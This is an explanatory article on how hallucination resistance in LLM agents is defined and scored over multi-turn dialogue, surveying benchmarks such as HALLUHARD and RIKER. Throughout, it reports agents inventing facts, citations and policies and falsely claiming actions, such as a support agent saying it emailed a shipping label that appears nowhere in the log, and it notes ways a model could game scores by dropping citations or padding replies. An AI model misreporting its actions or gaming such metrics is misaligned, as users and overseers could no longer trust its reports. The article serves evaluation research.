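# Hallucination resistance in LLM agents: how it is scored over multi-turn dialogue and how context affects it

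## What hallucination resistance is and how it can be counted in a conversation

A language model hallucinates when it presents as fact a statement that neither its knowledge nor the material in its context supports. The statement may be a date, a court case, a refund rule or the result of a database search that never ran. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

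Hallucination resistance is how well an agent avoids such statements under stated test conditions. Researchers report it as a hallucination rate, where lower is better, or as a score, where higher is better. An agent here means a language model together with its instructions, tools, memory and supplied documents. Its context is everything the model receives when it writes a reply, including the conversation so far. Context design means choosing what to include in the context, in what order and with what labels. A turn is one user message and the agent's reply to it.

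Common usage is looser than the definition above. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so. The definition includes the words "presents as fact" because a confident invention gives the reader no warning to check it, unlike a reply that begins "I am not sure, but maybe".

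### Two standards of support

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls a statement an extrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data and an intrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the context. For example, if a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model describes its collection of novels, the hallucination is extrinsic. In the paper's example of an intrinsic hallucination, a document in the context states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The Olympics did take place in Paris, but the answer is still a hallucination because the document does not support it.

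That verdict looks pedantic for the Olympics but makes sense for an agent that answers from a company's handbook. If the agent ignores the handbook and happens to be right, nothing in its method protects the next customer. Not everyone draws the line at support, though. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so that a lucky guess is no hallucination, while noting that the rival definition by grounding is common. (Grounding means support for a claim in an identifiable source, such as a cited work or a supplied document.)

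The context standard is easier to apply because a scorer can read the context but cannot directly see what a model knows. Researchers therefore estimate a model's knowledge indirectly. Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most models trained on it, and add questions about things that do not exist. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object that a model may have learned a fact elsewhere, and they require citations that a scorer can follow. Kim and colleagues reword the question without adding information. If any rewording produces the right answer, the model had access to the knowledge and misapplied it. If none does, the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible. In their experiments, about ten rewordings were enough to give stable labels, though another rewording could still produce an answer that the first ten missed.

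### Errors that are not hallucinations

An answer can be wrong without being invented. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. When a user asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model answers Tokyo, 2021. Its training data support that answer, so the fault is outdated knowledge. In a retrieval error, the search tool fetches the wrong document and the agent accurately reports its contents. A reasoning error is a faulty inference from correct information, such as Fan and colleagues' example of 1 + 1 = 3.

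These problems are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. An up-to-date document corrects outdated knowledge, and a better search tool fixes bad retrieval. Bang and colleagues point out that abstention (saying that one does not know or that the material does not contain the answer) prevents hallucinations but adds no knowledge.

Other researchers define hallucination more broadly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) takes its question types partly from an older taxonomy that lists outdated knowledge and reasoning failures among the causes of hallucination. Some cases are hard to classify under any scheme. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination because the answer contradicts the prompt, but it could equally be called a counting error. Two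 benchmarks that classify such cases differently will report different hallucination rates for the same model.

### What agents invent

A model without tools can only misstate things. An agent can also misstate what it has done. The scoring rubric of *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate business software, lists the main forms:

- an invented identifier, name, timestamp or web address, which the agent treats as real
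- a claim to have finished a task when the evidence shows otherwise
- a claim to have taken an action that appears nowhere in the log
- a tool ability or endpoint that does not exist
- information found neither in the prompt nor in any tool's output

The rubric keeps all of these apart from faulty logic, from forgetting and from guessing without checking.

*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, separates errors in calling a tool from errors in reading what it returned, such as mistaking a 2018 case for a 2008 one. Under the definition used here, the misread date is a hallucination once the agent states it, because the context contradicts it. Searching the wrong database is a different kind of mistake because it asserts nothing. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) would count both as hallucinations. Their survey, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, extends the term to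 "fictitious or erroneous operations" in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication between agents. That breadth suits a catalogue of agent failures, but a rate based on it would be a poor measure of how often agents invent things.

Citations can fail in two ways. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the agent gets its details wrong. In a content failure, the source does not support the claim, whether or not it exists. Agents can also invent policies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages after its support chatbot told a customer he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow.

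The agent may also misreport the conversation itself, for instance by attributing a preference to the user that they never stated. *LexAgentHallu* calls this memory hallucination and applies the term only to multi-turn dialogues and long runs of agent steps, because a single exchange has no earlier turns to misreport.

### What more turns add to a test

In a single-turn test, every agent gets the same input. In a multi-turn test, each agent also reads its own earlier replies from the second turn on, so two agents that start from the same question may have rather different inputs by the third. The context also grows as messages and tool outputs accumulate. The user may accept a fabricated claim, build on it or challenge it. Testers usually simulate the user with a language model that reads the conversation and writes the next message, as Fan and colleagues do.

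Suppose an agent invents a fee in turn 1 and mentions it again in turn 2. By then the fee is in the context because the agent put it there, so a scorer who accepts anything in the context as support would pass the second mention. A careful test therefore has to state that the agent's own earlier statements don't count as evidence.

*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is, as far as its creators know, the first benchmark for dialogue-level hallucination. It contains 1,103 dialogues of six to ten rounds in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 conversed with a second copy of itself. The dialogues covered knowledge questions, practical tasks, small talk and mathematics problems. In the knowledge and task dialogues, the researchers rewrote user lines that did not sound human, then had the model regenerate its responses. Human annotators found a hallucination in 43% of dialogues. The share ranged from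 36% in the task dialogues to 50% in mathematics, where every reasoning error counted as a hallucination.

Chen and colleagues then used the labelled dialogues to test how well other models could detect the hallucinations. GPT-4 did best among the models that worked without extra help, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of about 50 out of 100. *DiaHalu* shifted hallucination detection from single sentences or passages to whole conversations. However, its transcripts are fixed, so a new agent tested on it reads other models' dialogues instead of holding its own.

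### One dialogue, five results

A short invented dialogue shows how much the unit of counting matters. In it, a customer asks a shop's support agent about returning a pair of headphones.

In turn 1, the agent makes four claims. Its documents or order tool support three of them: the return window, the packaging rule and the delivery date. The fourth, a $10 restocking fee, appears in neither. In turn 2, the customer asks how to send the headphones back, and the agent makes five claims. Three are supported, one repeats the fee, and one says that the agent has just emailed her a shipping label, though there is no email in the log. In turn 3, she asks about an exchange instead. The agent makes three supported claims and, when asked whether a newer model will be in stock next week, says that it has no information on that.

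| Unit of counting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 3 invented out of 12 | 25% |
| Mean of the turn rates | (25% + 40% + 0%) ÷ 3 | about 22% |
| Reply | 2 of 3 replies contain an invention | 67% |
| Conversation | 1 of 1 conversations contains an invention | 100% |
| Distinct inventions | the fee and the label | 2 |

All five results are correct. The rate by claim gives long replies more weight, while the mean of the turn rates gives every reply the same weight. Padding a reply with true statements lowers both. If the agent had added twelve more true statements about exchanges in turn 3, its rate by claim would have dropped to 12.5%, but the customer would have been no better informed about the fee. Padding doesn't lower the rates by reply and by conversation, but these rates don't distinguish one false claim from ten. Counting the second mention of the fee is reasonable if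 each mention might mislead, but it is double counting if the aim is to learn how many false things the customer now believes.

Some tests record where a hallucination began. *AgentHallu* (2026) marks whether each agent run contains a hallucination and names the step responsible. For the headphones dialogue, such a scheme would presumably give "yes, turn 1". That result helps with debugging the fee but omits the label that was never sent.

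Small rates per turn also add up over long conversations. If the chance of an invention in any one turn is *p*, and turns are independent, the chance of at least one invention in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5% and 25 turns, this is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. To keep the chance at 10% over the same 25 turns, the agent would need a rate of roughly 0.4% per turn. *DiaHalu*'s rate of 43% per dialogue, at an average of 6.9 rounds, corresponds to about 8% per round by the same formula.

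The assumption that errors are independent is convenient but probably false, since agents sometimes repeat their own errors. At a given rate per turn, clustered errors make it less likely that a conversation contains any invention. In the extreme case, one conversation in twenty has an invention in every turn and the other nineteen have none. The average rate per turn is still 5%, but only 5% of conversations are affected. Converting a rate per turn into a rate per conversation therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

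### Denominators, abstentions and test conditions

The choice of denominator matters even more when a model can abstain. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a test of factual recall in which a judge model (a language model that scores another's output) marks each answer as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). Their hallucination rate is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), which excludes correct answers. They also report an index, 100 × (*c* − *i*) divided by the number of questions.

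Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from accuracy, so the model answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Bang and colleagues report refusals separately and count errors as a share of the questions attempted, which here gives 12 or 13%. Artificial Analysis divides the errors by the number of questions the model did not get right, which gives about 57%. That figure measures how often the model answers wrongly instead of declining when it lacks the answer. Reading it as the share of all answers that are wrong would overstate that share nearly fivefold.

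A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, which is more than it answered correctly.

Other formulas also have quirks in how they count abstentions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes them from the denominator in its basic check of whether a model knows what it is describing. If two models each invent ten answers to 100 questions, the one that answers every question scores 10% and the one that abstains on half scores 20%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of agent memory in healthcare, divides confident wrong answers by all wrong answers, counting refusals as wrong. An agent that fails two of 100 questions and invents both answers scores 100%, while one that fails 50, with 25 invented answers and 25 refusals, scores 50%.

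*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts the cases in which a model answered when it should have abstained. The fabrication rate is the share of questions with no available answer to which the model gives a specific answer. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect zero, so the rate needs to be paired with the share of answerable questions that the model refuses. An index that penalises errors does not fully solve this problem. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always abstained would have scored 0 on their index, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested.

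A measured hallucination rate also depends on the test conditions and the selection of cases. Jackson and colleagues gave models no tools or documents and told them that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. The resulting rate may not carry over to the same model inside a support agent with a handbook, a search tool and instructions to be helpful. *AgentHallu* kept only runs on which four judge models disagreed, which is a sensible way to collect hard cases but makes the runs a poor basis for estimating how often agents hallucinate. Version 1.1 of *AA-Omniscience* dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

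A figure such as "5% hallucination" therefore means little unless the reader knows what was counted, how the scorer treated abstentions and what information was in the agent's context. Researchers make these choices differently because they disagree about what to score. Some define resistance as the share of an agent's claims that a scorer finds supported by their sources. Others define it as the agent's readiness to abstain when neither its knowledge nor the material it has contains the answer. A third group treats it as a property of the whole agent that can be seen only when a panel of judge models scores a full transcript, including tool calls.

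## The view that resistance is the share of claims a source supports

On this view, an agent's hallucination resistance is the share of its factual claims that an identifiable source supports. A scorer can measure this share even in an open conversation, where a test designer cannot list every good reply beforehand. For example, a user might ask a legal assistant whether a pun can serve as a trademark, and then how the answer applies to the name of a particular snack. The scorer can split the assistant's replies into separate factual claims and look up each one.

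The argument for this view starts with how people use answers. A lawyer who copies a citation into a brief needs the case to exist and the brief to describe the ruling accurately. It doesn't matter to her whether the model saw the case in training, so a scorer who checks the citation doesn't need to find out. The method works on replies of any length, on any topic with a public literature. It also shows which kind of error a model makes, which is useful because inventing sources and misreporting real ones need different remedies.

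Fan and colleagues developed this view for multi-turn dialogue in *HALLUHARD* (February 2026). They wanted a new benchmark because the old ones, which mostly tested single exchanges and relied on judges of limited ability, had become too easy for models.

### Conversations that demand citations

The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding in Elixir, Python, R and Scala. The model under test answers an opening question, and the simulated user writes a follow-up after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three turns. In an example on the project's site, the user asks what it means for a language model to hallucinate, then asks for a straightforward benchmark, then complains that the suggested one is rather simplistic and asks about open-ended text.

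For the legal domain, the instructions tell the simulated user to ask one specific, natural question that a practitioner or student might raise next. They don't tell it to doubt the model's claims, so the test mostly shows how a model behaves with an interested, trusting user. Because the follow-ups depend on the replies, a model that mentions an obscure precedent in turn 1 may have to explain it in turn 2, while a vaguer model gets an easier question.

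Every question, including follow-ups, requires inline citations in the answer. For legal questions, each sentence that relies on an authority must end with a citation, to the page where possible. This requirement makes the rest of the method workable because it commits the model to a particular source, so the scorer doesn't have to search for any page that agrees with the claim.

### From a reply to a verdict

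The project's site includes an example of a failed claim in a model's output: that SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, covers diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. The output cites the 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark.

First, a language model extracts each claim in the reply that carries a citation, together with its source. Under the instructions for law, the model skips expressions of uncertainty and any case that the reply mentions without saying what the court held. It accepts a source from a closing list only if the reply clearly ties that source to a particular statement, and it must not guess.

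Fan and colleagues then sample five claims at random from each reply, or all of them if there are fewer. For each sampled claim, the judge searches the web and can search again if the first results are inconclusive. It opens the pages it finds, filters them and reads the full text, including PDFs.

The judge then gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content. A reference to a court case passes only if the party names, volume, page, court and year all match, where the model gave them. A citation too vague to identify one source fails, and the judge may not silently correct a wrong one. The content passes only if the source supports the whole claim, so a sentence that makes two points fails if the source supports only one of them.

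A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails on either reference or content. The SimpleQA claim passes on reference, since the paper exists and the details are right, but it fails on content because the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

Two exceptions work in the model's favour. If the model says it needs to check a source or is unsure of its contents, that counts as an abstention, not a hallucination. A claim is also not counted as a hallucination if a block, a timeout or a "not found" error stops the judge from opening the pages it needs. This is fair to models that cite paywalled journals, but it makes the measured hallucination rate a little too low if some of those claims are false. An invented web address also produces a "not found" error, so the judge has to search to find out whether the source exists at another address.

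For law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is then

*H* = hallucinated claims ÷ judged claims × 100%

Code needs a different unit. A program may call a function that the reply itself defines a few lines earlier. If the judge searched the web for that function alone, it would find nothing and report an invention. The judge for coding, GPT-5-mini with web search, therefore reads the whole reply and looks for packages that do not exist, wrong installation instructions, and functions that do not exist or do not work as described. One such error is enough to fail the reply:

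*H* = hallucinated replies ÷ all replies × 100%

The two formulas measure different things. A rate of 26% in coding means that about one reply in four contains at least one invention. A rate of 45% in law means that nearly half of the sampled claims failed, and the share of replies with at least one failure would be higher still. The benchmark's overall score is the unweighted average of the four domains, so it combines three rates by claim with one rate by reply. It can be used to rank models on this benchmark, but it is not a share of claims or of replies.

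To limit the cost of judging, the main results use 100 opening questions in each of the three cited domains and all 200 in coding. For each model, that gives at most 1,500 claims per cited domain (100 questions × 3 turns × 5 claims) and 600 coding replies.

### What changed from SAFE

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checked claims by web search before this benchmark did. A language model splits a long answer into atomic facts, statements small enough to be true or false on their own, and searches the web for evidence on each one. The score depends on how many facts the search results support.

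SAFE accepts support for a claim from anywhere on the web, whereas the newer method requires it to come from the source that the model named. This is a harder test, and a reader can repeat it. The newer judge also opens the document, while SAFE uses only the short extracts that a search engine returns.

For example, SAFE and the newer judge disagreed about a claim on leptoquarks, hypothetical particles that could affect how certain other particles decay. The model had cited a long review article. SAFE read only search extracts, which described the article in general terms, and wrongly rejected the claim. The newer judge opened the article, found the passage on those decays and accepted the claim.

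Missing context of this kind explained about half of the cases in which the newer judge's content verdict was right and SAFE's was wrong. In the rest, the two differed over how closely a claim's wording must match its source, which reading more text does not resolve. Because the comparison covers just ten replies with about 120 claims, it is better evidence of how extracts mislead a judge than of how often this happens. Human annotators agreed with the newer judge on these claims about 88% of the time.

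### How often the models failed

The models in the published results all came out between August and December 2025. The table gives their hallucination rates as percentages, at default settings and averaged over the three turns.

| Model | Average | Coding | Medicine | Research | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9 | 54.7 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 63.5 |
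| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 50.3 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 36.8 | 72.7 | 79.4 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 95.7 | 92.9 | 67.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 37.2 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 51.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 44.8 |
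| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5 | 48.3 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 31.7 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 75.8 | 67.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8 | 74.6 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 55.7 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 80.1 | 61.8 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 70.0 |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | 77.1 | 59.2 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 67.7 |

Without search, every model failed on more than 70% of its sampled claims in research and medicine. This means that for most cited claims, the source did not exist as described or did not fully support the claim. That matters to a doctor who wants to check an answer, but the rate of false medical statements could be much lower than the failure rate.

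Larger models did better within each family. The average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for the full GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku to 60.0% for Claude Opus. Newer models did better too, with GPT-5.2 13 points below GPT-5. The 2026 models would probably have lower rates still, so the table is less useful for judging current agents than for comparing conditions, such as the same model with and without search. Rates also rose from turn to turn in the cited domains and fell in coding, which the three-turn averages don't show.

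### What web search repairs

Search cut the average for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 roughly in half, from 60.0% to 30.2%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking, a version that reasons before it answers, it fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. The summary on the project's site gives about 30% for Fan and colleagues' two strongest configurations together, which understates the figure for GPT-5.2. The test doesn't show how much search would help the other models, because Gemini's search tool returned links that the judge could not open and the open-weight models had no built-in search.

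The gains varied by domain. Opus improved by more than 50 points in both research and medicine and by about 12 in law, but its hallucination rate in coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. GPT-5.2-thinking improved by roughly 23 points in research and 25 in medicine, and its hallucination rate halved in coding but rose from 33.5% to 35.6% in law.

Both increases could be chance. The rate rose by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and 3.3 points for Opus in coding. If the sampled claims were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 1.7 and 2.6 points. Claims from one conversation often share a source, so the true uncertainty is larger. The researchers also ran GLM-4.7 at three temperatures (a setting for how random a model's choice of words is), and its legal rate varied between 64.6% and 69.4% with no consistent direction. There is therefore little reason to think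 that search made either model worse. It remains unclear why search brought no clear gain in these two cases when it helped so much elsewhere.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. The last column below is the second rate minus the first.

| Model | Reference failure | Content failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7 |
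| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5 |

Content failures outnumber reference failures in every row, partly because of the scoring rule. Under the instructions for law, a claim whose reference fails also fails on content automatically, and the instructions for research are similar. The difference between the columns is more informative than which column is larger, because it approximates the share of claims that cite a real, correctly described source that does not support them.

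On that reading, search barely changed how accurately GPT-5.2-thinking represented real papers. The share of its claims that cited a real, correctly described source that did not support them stayed at about 45%. The model improved overall only because it cited fewer sources that were missing or misdescribed. For Opus, the same share fell by half. A developer who looked only at the overall rates would see that search helped both models to different degrees, but would miss that GPT-5.2-thinking still misreports its sources about as often as before.

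The researchers offer an explanation for the hallucinations that persist. Titles of papers and names of functions appear all over the web, so a model sees them often in training, but the results of a paper's third experiment may appear only in the paper. Search should supply those details, but the models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model can therefore confirm that a paper exists and still have to guess at the details.

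Claude also cited many more encyclopaedic sources than GPT did, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. This probably explains some of the difference between the two. An encyclopaedia article is easy to open and is written in general terms, so a claim based on it has a better chance of full support. The rate does not measure whether the source suited the question. A model could lower it by citing easier sources, which would leave a researcher who needed the original paper worse off.

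### More reasoning, mixed results

Reasoning before answering lowered GPT-5's average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8%. GPT-5.2's rate fell by five points, mostly because of improvement in law. But in Python, both models hallucinated more with reasoning than without it (34.7% against 28.7% for GPT-5). DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its non-reasoning one.

The amount of reasoning had a less predictable effect. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus's rate fell only from 46.2% at low effort to 44.8% at high. GPT-5.2 also did better on legal questions at high effort without search than at its default medium effort with search.

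Fan and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning can raise the risk of hallucination because it leads to longer replies with more claims. This effect shows up in the number of failed claims but not in the failure rate, which rises only if the extra claims fail more often than the others. At low effort, Opus cited 734 different sources in its legal answers, and the extractor found 1,184 claims to judge. At high effort, Opus cited 1,073 sources, and the extractor found 1,454 claims. The failure rate stayed almost constant, so the number of failed claims among those judged rose from about 550 to about 650.

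### Claims that the method cannot see

The citation requirement excludes uncited claims, such as those in the headphones dialogue from the previous section. The shop's agent made 12 claims, including claims about the invented fee and the shipping label it never sent. None of them carried a citation, so the extractor would return an empty list, leaving no claims from which to calculate a hallucination rate.

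The benchmark's demand for citations narrows this gap, but only as far as models comply. Uncited sentences carry no penalty, so a model that left its least reliable statements uncited would score better than one that cited everything. This could have happened with Opus at low effort, where the extractor found 316 fewer claims than the maximum of 1,500. Some of those replies may have said less or expressed more doubt, and others may have made claims without a source. A separate count of uncited factual sentences would distinguish the two. It would also discourage models from learning to drop citations, which is a risk if developers start training models to improve the score.

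The requirement can also be too harsh. In one case, the judge failed a citation to an article on physics teaching because the model gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. A human annotator accepted the same reference. If the claim was true and the article supported it, the error did the user no harm, but the judge still counted it as a hallucination. A wrong year or a misspelt party name could have the same result.

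Bad citations can reasonably count as hallucinations because a model that attributes a finding to a paper makes a claim about the paper as well as about the world. If the finding is not in the paper, the model has invented the claim about the paper, even if the finding is true and was published elsewhere. The definition of hallucination used here covers this case, but it fits a wrong page number less well, since few readers would call that an invention. Reporting minor errors in a separate column would keep the strict standard without letting typing mistakes inflate the main rate.

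The judge checks a sample of five cited claims from each reply. Suppose one reply makes five cited claims, one of them wrong, and another makes 40, eight of them wrong. The judge checks every claim in the first reply and, on average, finds one error among the five it samples from the second. Both count as 20%, although the second reply contains eight times as many errors.

Fan and colleagues defend the sampling as a way to keep models comparable. A model can raise its accuracy by saying little, so benchmarks that count atomic claims usually also report recall, which is how much of the relevant information a reply contains. Fan and colleagues argue that a fixed random sample reduces this problem. It does stop one very long reply from dominating a model's score. In effect, the score becomes close to the mean of each reply's rate instead of the rate over all claims, which is a reasonable choice.

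A model can still get a perfect score by making only three obvious claims with good citations. Such a reply also counts for less than a full one because it adds only three claims to the total. A model can also pad its reply with easy statements, so that a random draw of five claims will mostly pick those. Detecting either tactic would require measuring how well the reply answered the question, which the benchmark deliberately leaves out so that the score reflects only ungrounded claims. Publishing the number of claims per reply beside each rate would at least alert readers to the problem.

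### Checking claims against the dialogue too

A web search also cannot show whether an agent has contradicted itself. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) splits each turn into atomic claims and checks them against both trusted sources and the dialogue so far. It sorts the statements it cannot verify into four kinds: subjective statements, those the evidence contradicts, those with no evidence, and abstentions.

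The headphones dialogue shows why the sorting is useful. "These are a great choice for travel" is subjective, and no source could settle it. The $10 fee lacks evidence if the shop's documents don't mention fees, but the documents contradict it if they list returns as free. The reply that the agent has no information on next week's stock is an abstention. Lewis and colleagues point out that older metrics either treat each response in isolation or count everything unverifiable as an error. Under the second approach, an agent would lose points for an honest "I don't know" just as it does for the fee.

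The dialogue history can support a claim about the conversation, such as that the customer asked about an exchange. It can also reveal a contradiction, for instance if the agent mentions a fee in turn 1 and denies it in turn 2. But it cannot support a claim about the shop's policy that rests only on what the agent said earlier.

Lewis and colleagues tested the method with eight language models on four existing sets of dialogues. It detected hallucinations substantially better than a plain judge model or FActScore, an earlier metric that also scores a text by its atomic facts. Including the dialogue history substantially improved the detection of contradictions, and the method identified abstentions reliably. These results show how well a checker finds errors in dialogues, but they give little evidence of how often a current agent would make such errors in a live conversation, which the citation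 benchmark measures.

A natural next step would be to run a checker of this kind on the conversations that Fan and colleagues generate, so that uncited claims are checked too. The difficulty is deciding which source to check them against. For a shop's agent, the handbook and the order log are enough, because a rule or an action that appears in neither is very probably invented. For a question about medical research, the trusted source is the whole literature, and a search that finds nothing may mean that the model made the claim up or that the search was poor. A citation removes much of that doubt because the judge knows where to look. Without citations, many claims would fall into the group with no evidence, and the hallucination rate would depend on whether the scorer counts those claims as invented.

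A score based on supported claims ignores abstentions, even when they are separated out. An agent that abstained on half of the questions and answered the rest well would get an excellent score, whether or not the questions it abstained on had answers.

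## The view that resistance is declining to answer when the answer is not there

To judge whether an agent was right to abstain, a tester has to know whether the question had an answer. The surest way is to ask questions that have none. For example, if a lease has no pet clause and the tester asks how much the pet deposit is, the agent should reply that the lease doesn't give one. The tester knows in advance that any amount the agent names is made up.

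Defining resistance as a readiness to abstain is attractive mainly because it makes scoring simple. Nobody has to trace a claim to its source or decide how closely a paraphrase must follow the original. A short program can compare the reply with the expected "unknown", so the test needs no judge model, and the same reply always gets the same mark. The result is also easier to interpret than an ordinary wrong answer, which may come from a misread page or a faulty calculation.

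A tester can't easily be sure that the answer is missing. In a real company's files, the pet deposit might be mentioned in an email that the tester never opened.

### Documents made from a database

RIKER, a benchmark that Roig (2025) introduced in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids this problem by creating the facts before the documents. A program fills a database with made-up people, companies, addresses, dates and amounts, and records who rents from whom and which clauses each lease includes or lacks. Templates then turn these records into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, varying the tone, section order and standard wording. No language model writes any of the text. The same people appear across the three kinds of document, so the agent who closed a lease may also have a staff evaluation.

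The program also writes the questions, and it looks up or computes their answers in the database. They fall into three groups:

- Single-document questions ask for something that one document contains, such as the monthly rent in a certain lease.
- Aggregation questions need several documents, for example to count a landlord's leases or add up the rents.
- Probe questions have no answer. Some ask about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents, and others ask about a field that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit.

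For the missing people and companies, the program takes unused names from its own list. These look like the other names, so a model can't spot a probe by odd wording.

A new random seed produces a fresh set of documents with the same structure, so models can't have seen the test in training. When Roig ran four models on four such sets, the accuracy of the best models varied by less than 2%, and the ranking stayed the same.

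### Three measures

Roig calculates three rates from the answers. *Grounding* is the share of single-document questions that a model answers correctly. It measures only whether the model can find and read a fact that is there, so it is narrower than grounding in the sense of support for a claim. *Fabrication* is the share of probe questions to which the model gives a specific answer. *Faithfulness* is accuracy on both kinds of question together. Aggregation questions don't count towards any of the three, since a wrong total may come from an arithmetic error or a missed document.

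Faithfulness, which seems the most complete of the three measures, depends heavily on the mix of questions. In Roig's first study, single-document questions outnumbered probes by about five to one. At the shortest document length, Qwen3 Next 80B had a faithfulness of 86.0% although it invented answers to 40.9% of the probes. A later study, described below, gave the two kinds of question equal weight. With that mix, a program that replied "unknown" to everything would have a faithfulness of about 50%, ahead of three of the 35 models tested. Reporting fabrication and grounding as a pair is more informative, because the same program would have 0% fabrication and close to 0% grounding.

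Having too few probes can also distort a model's fabrication rate. The first study had 110 questions at the shortest length, only about 11 of them probes, and asked each one eight times. Repetition shows how consistently a model answers the same question, but adds little information about how it would answer others. Qwen3 Next's fabrication rate dropped from 40.9% to 9.6% when the documents became four times as long, probably because a few unrepresentative questions had inflated the first figure, not because long documents make the model more reliable. In the later study, which had many more probes, its lowest rates at those two lengths were 7.0% and 8.0%.

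### What happened as the documents grew

In the later study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 1 billion and several hundred billion parameters. The documents came to about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens. (A token is a piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word.) Each model answered the questions eight times at each of four temperatures, on up to three types of hardware. The experiment processed about 172 billion tokens in total.

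The table shows the fabrication rates of some of the models, in percent. Each is the model's lowest rate at any temperature and on any hardware.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not run |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.37 | 12.43 | not run |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35 | 7.36 | not run |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55 | 7.22 | not run |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
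| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.30 | 29.79 | 26.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98 | 32.15 | not run |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.35 | 28.33 | not run |

GLM 4.5 had the best result, 1.19% at the shortest length. The published percentages fit a set of 126 probes, so this would be 12 invented answers out of 1,008. Seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%, and the median model invented an answer to about one probe in four. These figures are flattering because Roig picked each model's best setting after seeing the results. A company using one of these models wouldn't know its best setting without running a similar test.

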